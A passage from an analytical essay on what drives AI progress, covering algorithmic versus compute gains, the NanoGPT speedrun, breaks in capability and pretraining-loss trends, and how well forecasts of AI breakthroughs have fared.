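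Their comparison suggests that better data matters more than all the design changes made after the transformer, at least for small models and these benchmarks. It doesn't cover the transformer itself, so it is consistent with the finding that the transformer was the largest single idea. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. Patel and Han add that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

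Nearly all of these figures leave out post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That gain would be larger than the one from Chinchilla rebalancing, but it isn't in the 3,360-fold total, which stops in 2023.

Estimates based on what models can do give another split. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain to methods that all developers share, compared with a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute at the frontier. Yet the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. Small models can now learn from the outputs of larger ones, and an ablation of network components would not measure the resulting reduction in compute, which may explain why Gundlach and colleagues found only small gains in small models.

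### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of many small improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The main track uses a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

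METR used Claude to sort the records by how original and difficult their ideas were. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a training schedule, produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, or 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute almost the same share to two large ideas. Deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5 in METR's analysis. One was Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters, which was later used to train large models including Kimi K2.

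The contest rules partly explain the contrast. They keep model size and data roughly fixed, so an idea that helps only in much larger models has little chance of setting a record. Much of the early progress also came from catching up with existing work. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

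*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the speedrun with Gundlach's own experiments. In the speedrun, models of GPT-2's size became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026, close to the long-run rate he had found for small models. But from 2019 to 2023, the years both studies cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while his experiments imply only a 2.9-fold gain. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one model size or on the speedrun's test, and that his experiments missed some real improvements.

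If he missed many small improvements, the 88 per cent is too high. But even if they made up the whole 6.5-fold gap between his total and Ho and colleagues', the two large ideas would still account for 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain. If the transformer's advantage had also stopped growing at 50-fold, the two ideas' share would be about half. Their share therefore depends mostly on how much better a transformer is than an LSTM at large scale, which nobody has measured directly.

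Small improvements clearly help make it cheaper to reach an existing level of performance. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better use of chips and 8-fold better data. The split is a guess, but all of the improvement came after the transformer was introduced.

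The list of records leaves out failed attempts. One student team tried dozens of ideas that didn't work before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds and brought the record to 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported about 10,000 runs by AI coding agents on a separate track that counts training steps instead of time. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours and cut the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The rules let them change only the optimiser, schedules, starting values and some settings, so they could not propose replacing the transformer.

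## Whether breakthroughs appear as jumps in the trend

If progress comes mostly from many small improvements, their sum should follow a smooth curve, which a forecaster can extend without knowing what the next ideas will be. But if a single idea is sometimes large enough to raise the curve, forecasts made before it will be too low.

A simple model shows how much averaging helps. Suppose ideas of equal value arrive at random, with an average of m per year. The progress made in one year then typically differs from the average by a fraction of

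1 / √m

If ideas arrive at an average of 100 a year, the total in a typical year is within about 10 per cent of that average, but if they arrive once every four years on average, most years have none and an occasional year has one, which is four times the yearly average.

A breakthrough can cause a step in the capability trend, which raises capability once without changing its growth rate, or a bend, which changes the growth rate itself. An idea like the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, should cause a bend.

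To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need frequent measurements on an unchanging scale and the date each lab adopted each idea. If one lab's progress speeds up when it adopts an idea while other labs stay on their old trends, the idea is probably the cause. If every lab speeds up at once, cheaper chips or a change in the tests is a more likely explanation.

### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its capabilities index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, with no outside tools.

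It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another a line that could bend, and a third a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five accelerated continuously, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection to a two-piece line, whose extra parameter can fit the last data point alone. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to earlier AI models and measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether the curves ranked the same when it left out individual models or blocks of time.

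Three of the four measures had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast. A single straight line worked best for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at WeirdML's restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

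This is good evidence that the trend changed in 2024, but weaker evidence that a single idea caused the change. Some of the continuously accelerating curves did almost as well as the separate lines. Within the same few months, labs also began using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. And the best-performing method sorts models by whether they are reasoning models, so a forecaster in early 2024, before any existed, could not have used it to draw the second line.

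### When the break happened

A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by 90 per cent. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The April date counts against the view that reasoning models caused the break in the ECI, because OpenAI did not release the first one until September.

A jump can make a break look earlier than it was. Suppose scores rise by a points a year until time T, then jump by J points and rise by b points a year. If both lines are extended, they cross before the jump, at

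T − J / (b − a)

If growth went from 8 to 15 points a year, a jump of 3 points would make the two trend lines cross about five months too early. A fitted line that can bend but not jump would tend to bend near that crossing. Developers may also have been using reinforcement learning before September. Another commenter in the discussion of METR's trend recalled that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected Anthropic had used reinforcement learning.

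METR's scale is also distorted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By METR's estimates, the best models moved through most of this easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024. That could have exaggerated progress in those years, but it doesn't explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

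Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for these errors in several ways. A systematic error could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The analysis could not rule out a bias from METR giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, if it did so.

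### Breaks at different labs

The breaks at individual labs are more informative than the industry's combined curve. That curve changed only once, although nostalgebraist identified two breaks, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's models took the lead after its break and set the frontier's trend. Anthropic was catching up with the leader when it sped up, so the frontier's speed did not double again.

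Scores for single labs are also uneven. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 141.6 in February 2025, 7.5 points above the company's best model of four months earlier. Anthropic's next three releases, up to August, added a total of only 2.2 points. The jump could be smaller than 7.5 points, because the uncertainty ranges of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the earlier model overlap, but the pattern looks more like a single jump than a lasting change in the rate of improvement.

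Anthropic had a reasoning model at least six months before its growth rate changed, which complicates nostalgebraist's suggestion that reinforcement learning caused both labs' accelerations. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration would have to be either a later increase in the scale of that training or help from AI, which METR credits with most of the acceleration.

Scaling up one method may also produce only a temporary acceleration. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a comment written when xAI's Grok 4 was new, suggested that reinforcement learning compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute. If the acceleration ended soon after it caught up, it would move the old trend forward by less than a year in total. That was a reasonable guess about a new method, but the ECI has kept rising at about the faster rate since then.

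### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The sharpest break in any published series is in the pretraining losses that Pachocki released on 22 November 2026. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

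The slow period's line of 0.022 a year averages an early drop and a long plateau. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that it then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. METR's range for the acceleration is four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

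Loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year on average from GPT-3.5 until OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results in 2026, by which time it had reached about 0.76. OpenAI was behind this average trend for two or three years and then caught up within months.

The capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December discusses this mismatch for both the ECI and METR's own index. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A lab can improve this skill while its loss stays flat, as OpenAI did when it turned GPT-4o's level of pretraining into o1 and o3. Since both indexes let models write as much as they need, their scores combine this skill with the ability that loss measures, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted from one to the other.

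If this is right, OpenAI's record contains two large changes that partly hide each other. Capability sped up in 2024 while loss was flat, and loss began to fall quickly in 2026 while capability stayed on its new trend. A forecaster who extended the ECI trend from 2025 would have done well without knowing that the source of the gains was about to change. But the absence of a break in the indexes is not strong evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR researchers' own index, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

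### New ideas, more compute or help from AI

**More compute** could explain much of OpenAI's fall in loss. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs, but OpenAI has not published that figure. A rough calculation is still possible. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). At that rate, going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about

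(0.90 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 30

times as much effective compute. Two years of ordinary growth in frontier training compute, at four- or fivefold a year, gives a factor of 16 to 25. So a lab that had put off two years of scaling could get most of the way with little improvement in its methods. The true requirement is probably higher than 30, because part of the loss comes from unpredictable text and no amount of compute can remove it.

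This calculation fits gw's account of a two-year failure to scale up pretraining. The timing also fits, since five or six months passed between the model code-named Spud, in about March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it.

Bigger runs are a less convincing explanation at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, many of them far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If Anthropic's models improved this quickly without especially large runs, better methods or data must account for much of the improvement.

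New ideas probably contributed at OpenAI as well, but a sudden fall in loss can come from dozens of small refinements, rather than one big idea, if a lab applies them together in its next large training run. The curve then shows a step even though the research was steady. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, according to gw. Telling whether a fall came from many refinements or one big idea would require the lab's internal test records, with the gain from each change.

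**Help from AI** is the least likely cause of the break itself. A model that appeared in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, when agents did much less of the work. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), another Chinese report, OpenAI's agents finished only 23 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026, and that share doubled by October. The report also says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. AI could therefore have helped to keep the loss falling later in the year, even if people found most of the ideas behind the first drop.

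According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that 2027 could "conceivably" bring "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining. He seems to be comparing this to the wave of mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. He knows OpenAI's unpublished work, which gives his view some weight. But he commits to very little by saying "conceivably", and he gives no probability or description of what would count as fundamental, so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether he was right.

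### Whether the measurement is at fault

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. The size is a limited problem because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them. The larger risk is that the text, which comes from one company's code, may not represent any other text.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the steepening may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. The curve could therefore have steepened because OpenAI changed its training mix, while the models improved much less on other kinds of text.

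Ivanov tested part of this objection. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results were nearly the same whichever set he used. This makes a large artefact less likely, but it doesn't rule one out at OpenAI, because a sudden shift towards code there in early 2026 would not show up in other developers' models. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing its losses on ordinary prose.

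OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether its figures correct for this. Loss per token equals loss per character multiplied by the average number of characters per token, so if a new tokeniser makes tokens 5 per cent longer, an equally good model's loss rises from 0.90 to 0.945. If the figures aren't corrected, the switch may have hidden progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

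The losses that Kaplan published in December provide a partial check, because Anthropic used different data. According to Techkoll, METR thinks these losses also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. An artefact limited to OpenAI's code would not produce a similar change at Anthropic, so some acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

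### Breaks in other technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made the broadest historical comparison. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) summarised its investigation of 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to achieve the same gain:

size of jump = (new value − value the old trend predicted) / old yearly growth

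It found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The group had often chosen trends because someone suspected a jump, so these counts overstate how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

A bigger idea can produce a smaller jump in a trend, as happened with superconductors. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that a ceramic could superconduct at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. This was a conceptual surprise, but the temperature was only slightly above the previous record. The big jump, to 93 degrees, came a few months later, when other researchers replaced the lanthanum in the recipe with yttrium.

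Past breakthroughs in AI have been small by this measure. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and an equal fall the next year would have brought it to 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet reached 16.4 per cent using only the contest's data, which put it about three years ahead of that trend.

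The same calculation makes the jump from the first reasoning models look even smaller. Epoch AI's score for the best model rose by about 6.3 points a year between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.3, which was 6.4 points above that trend, or about one year ahead of it.

These results support the view that even important ideas rarely produce enormous jumps in AI. But measuring a jump in years of earlier progress makes it look small if the field was already moving quickly, and AlexNet matters mostly for what it led to. Neither calculation captures a change in the growth rate, which has a much larger effect than a single jump if it lasts for several years.

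### What extrapolation got right and wrong

Extending the old trend in Epoch AI's scores from May 2024 to September 2026 gives a predicted top score of about 147. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the actual leader, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 166. The prediction is about 19 points too low, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

A line drawn after the break predicts much more accurately. The best score rose by 14.6 points a year between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November 2025. Extending that rate to September 2026 predicts 166, which matches the actual score exactly. The exact match is partly luck, since each line passes through only two models and Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds benchmarks. But it shows that the faster trend lasted at least ten months beyond the data used to draw the line. Ivanov cites a slightly higher frontier trend of 16.6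 points a year.

Time horizons show the same pattern. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and later one of about three and a half months for recent models. Over two years, that is the difference between an 11-fold increase and a 116-fold one. METR's original report had mentioned a possible acceleration, but only six data points supported it, so METR kept the slower rate as its main estimate. Forecasters who wait for clear evidence that the trend has changed can be a year or more late, but if they react to every short run of good models, they will see changes that haven't happened.

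The choice of trend line matters even more for the losses. overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the rate before February 2026, but under five months at the rate since then.

Neither rate indicates what those capabilities would be. OpenAI could use scaling laws to predict a model's loss before training it, but no one could tell from the loss that 0.76 would be enough for major new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made this point about OpenAI's chart in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

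## Forecasting the next breakthrough

A forecaster could know how often breakthroughs come without knowing when the next one will arrive or what it will be. Insurers are in this position with house fires. But insurers can learn from thousands of past fires, while AI has had only a few large breakthroughs, and people disagree about which advances count.

### How often breakthroughs come

In 2025 Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that massively broke the trend. One was deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet. The other, less certainly, was scaled-up pretraining, starting with OpenAI's first GPT. That is about one per decade, though he was also open to a rate of one every 7 years or one every 20.

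Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* estimates that advances on the scale of the transformer or reasoning models come once every few years. One reader replied that they come at least every five years or so. Another listed seven in ten years: skip connections (which made very deep networks trainable), the transformer, RLHF, the idea that scaling works, written-out reasoning steps, large mixture-of-experts models, and RL for reasoning. Newman answered that he would not defend his estimate and would love to see a more rigorous one.

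The estimates range from 0.05 to 0.7 breakthroughs a year, mostly because they use different thresholds for what counts as one. Greenblatt counts only breaks in the trend, and even a very important idea may just keep a trend going. He therefore leaves out the transformer, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gain they reconstructed. He also leaves out reasoning models, which he thought had caused somewhat above-trend progress but not a massive break. Epoch AI later found that growth in its capabilities index had sped up by 90 per cent in 2024, so his count depends on whether nearly doubling the growth rate is "massive".

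If the standard for what counts as a breakthrough drops over time, a slowing field can appear to be speeding up. Suppose four discoveries come after gaps of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and each adds half as much knowledge as the one before. Someone who counts all four as breakthroughs will see them coming faster, even though the field gains knowledge half as fast in the last gap as in the first.

Even with an agreed threshold, two events are too few to estimate the rate of breakthroughs precisely. If breakthroughs arrive at random, two in 20 years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from one every 83 years to one every 2.8 years.

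### What more research does to the odds

If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is

1 − e^(−rate × years)

At Greenblatt's rate of 0.1 breakthroughs a year, the chance of at least one in three years is 26 per cent. If research effort grows tenfold and the rate rises in proportion, to one a year, the chance is 95 per cent. If the rate instead rises with the square root of effort, the chance is 61 per cent. If the remaining ideas have become so much harder to find that the extra effort doesn't raise the rate, the chance stays at 26 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates.

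| Starting rate | Difficulty cancels the growth | Rate rises with the square root | Rate rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| One every 10 years | 26% | 61% | 95% |
| One every 7 years | 35% | 74% | 99% |
| Seven every 10 years | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

For small breakthroughs, the answer is almost always yes, regardless of how much extra research helps. For large ones, it depends mainly on how the rate of breakthroughs responds to research effort, which is the third premise. Merton's multiple discoveries suggested that the rate grows roughly as the square root of effort, before accounting for the growing difficulty of making breakthroughs.

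Greenblatt's count, which includes no massive breakthrough in the seven years between the first GPT and 2025, allows a rough test. Suppose research effort in those years averaged five times its level in the 2010s, which is probably an underestimate for compute. The chance of seeing no massive breakthrough would then have been about 3 per cent if the rate had risen in proportion to effort, 21 per cent if it had risen with the square root of effort, and 50 per cent if it had not risen at all. This is evidence against the most optimistic column, but a single seven-year period is too short to distinguish between the other two.

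The test is flawed because a trend gets harder to break as a field grows. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Greenblatt notes that trend-breaking advances should become rarer over time by the law of large numbers, since each idea is a smaller part of the total when more people contribute. He adds that a few research results may be worth far more than all the others, which would weaken this effect. So important ideas may have come faster since 2018 even if none of them broke the trend.

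Another commenter started from a rate of one major breakthrough per decade, based on research levels from 2010 to 2020, and suggested adjusting it for growth in the field. The adjustment would give newcomers less weight than earlier researchers, because more of them go over known ground, and would add weight for help from AI. The commenter thought a gradual improvement might bring the next breakthrough in four to six years instead of eight to twelve. The useful part of the proposal is its measure of progress, the number of novel experiments per researcher per month, though only labs could track it.

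Even if we knew the average rate of breakthroughs, the date of the next one would still be very uncertain. At one breakthrough per decade, the median wait is seven years, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls between one and 23 years. At one per year, the median wait is eight months, and the 80 per cent range runs from about six weeks to 28 months.

Forecasts that need several breakthroughs are even more sensitive to the assumed rate of breakthroughs. Newman thought that for AI to be able to do nearly all economic work within three or four years, there would have to be at least one breakthrough a year comparable to reasoning models. The chance of three or more such breakthroughs in three years is 8 per cent if they come once every three years on average, and 58 per cent if they come once a year on average.

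### Would a replacement arrive when scaling stalls?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is the best-known argument that the date of the next breakthrough hardly matters. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a new paradigm, but denies that this implies a long wait. He is responding to the view that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is therefore needed.

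To estimate the wait he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of a replacement within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of something equally revolutionary within three years and an even chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as that within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to be enough for AGI think it will take about the same three to five years.

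The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years, and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter, because the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will soon add to it. His argument holds only if research inputs keep growing, but OpenAI projects that growth in compute will slow from about 2028.

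The rule also has the threshold problem. Alexander's list of landmarks continues after the transformer with RLHF in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024. The rule predicts the next landmark within two years if applied to the 2024 entry, but a wait of 59 years if applied to the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. The gaps between the entries since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They are probably shrinking both because breakthroughs are speeding up dramatically and because the recent entries are smaller advances.

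In the more original second half of the essay, Alexander argues that new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue once an old method stopped turning compute into results efficiently, and that labs won't risk a new paradigm while the current one works. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while labs try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes where it left off at the same rate. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models lead all the way to AGI.

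Reasoning models are good evidence for this. Their ingredients had been available for years, and they took off just as many people were saying that progress had stalled. OpenAI's capability scores then kept rising even though its pretraining loss was flat.

The claim of a "few months" is harder to defend. Labs can copy an idea that quickly once somebody has shown that it works. DeepSeek and Anthropic both released reasoning models within about five months of OpenAI's first. But one commenter estimates that Anthropic took about a year and a half, and Google more than two years, to match OpenAI's earlier chatbots. Finding out which of many unproven proposals works should take longer still. Ross Taylor's team at Meta, for example, had nearly the right method for reasoning models before base models were good enough for it to work.

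Alexander anticipates this objection, arguing that labs spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. A large supply of chips would certainly help, but a new method needs its own series of test runs and may need data or training environments that nobody has collected.

His account also contains a tension, because if labs don't pursue new paradigms while the old one works, they will have fewer well-tested proposals when it fails. Sutskever made this complaint about scaling. Lu and colleagues found a narrowing of vocabulary in computer science, which is weak evidence of the same problem.

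The forecast also underestimated the rate of progress after 2024, which was roughly twice the old rate on Epoch AI's index. This error supports Alexander's case against complacency, but not his claim that one can simply extend the line. He is right that needing a new idea is a poor reason to expect decades of delay, but it is still reasonable to expect some delay. Its length is uncertain, and a few months would be near the short end.

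### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasts with specific dates are about what AI will be able to do or how fast research will go, not when a new idea will appear. They are still useful for testing whether breakthroughs can be predicted, because a surprise breakthrough should cause errors in them.

Expert forecasts have been unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier gave a date of 2060. The date moved 13 years earlier around the time ChatGPT was released, which suggests that respondents were reacting to the latest breakthrough as much as they were forecasting.

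Greenblatt's record is more informative because he gave numbers and then checked them. Early in 2025, he saw reasonably compelling arguments that scaled-up RL would cause very fast progress that year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains that this might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. That jump did not happen, and time horizons had been growing only somewhat faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024.

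By November 2025 he was sceptical of above-trend forecasts. Anthropic expected to have "powerful AI", roughly a system that could automate AI research and most remote work, by early 2027. In an estimate published by Redwood Research, he gave this a 6 per cent chance. He thought meeting that date would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough. He expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, and gave a 15 per cent chance that it would make them more than 10 times as fast.

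As Mowshowitz reports, Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR then estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic. The forecast was probably much too low, though it is not quite refuted, since METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. Greenblatt had also written that a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70 per cent faster. This is close to Cotra's reading of METR's result, in which labour sped up by a factor of about 10 and AI caused most of the acceleration. If she is right, he seems to have understood how faster engineering turns into progress but expected the faster engineering much later.

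So he expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. A forecaster who corrects for one error can easily make the opposite one. Anthropic's forecasts have also been wrong. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by about September 2025, but Greenblatt judged that this had not happened.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, although their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved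 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their dates had hardly changed and better modelling had made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, METR's assessment overturned the forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. Everyone in the group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They put the chance that AI able to automate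 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's old model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

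These methods agree fairly well, but most draw on the same company and several on the same report, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The February date is especially fragile because it comes from the few runs that were unlikely under the model. If the model's 4 per cent was a sound starting point, and METR was five times as likely to report this result if it was true as if it was false, the chance that it was true would still be only about 17 per cent. The forecasters decided instead that their model was wrong, which is reasonable because other evidence also points to acceleration, but they could not establish what the error was.

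Some people were not surprised. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks those who made large revisions had given too little weight to what the labs were saying. The labs see the evidence first, but they can also predict changes too soon, as Amodei did in his forecast about code.

None of these forecasters predicted a particular idea, or needed to. Their large errors came from misjudging how soon AI would speed up research, an input that was visibly growing.

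### A sudden surge in mathematics

Mathematics has since shown that a rate of discovery can change abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

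From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year. A forecaster relying on that history would have expected at most about half a solution in six months, but the actual rate was about 70 times as high. Constant-rate models, like the ones used above for AI breakthroughs, fail when a new kind of research labour becomes good enough to do the work.

AI systems' gold-medal standard performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 was a warning sign, but many mathematicians did not expect research results of this kind so soon. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to a batch of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Tim Santens called one of them "a result that I thought was complete science fiction".

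Even a correct forecast of how many problems in that batch would be solved would not have identified which ones. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent on a different set of problems, so the rate did not carry over from one set to the other either.

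Predicting the methods would have been even harder. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". Sauer knew the trick better than anyone, but he had not seen that it would work on these problems.

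A similar surge in ideas about AI is less certain for two reasons, although Pachocki has raised the possibility of an "avalanche" of pretraining advances in 2027. Mathematicians had already stated the problems, whereas the inventors of the transformer had to decide what was wrong with existing models. Testing is also much cheaper in mathematics. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and a computer can check a formal proof. In the example of a new attention layer, a single near-frontier test cost $2.8 million. The supply of chips would therefore limit a surge in AI research proposals much sooner.

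### Predicting which idea will work

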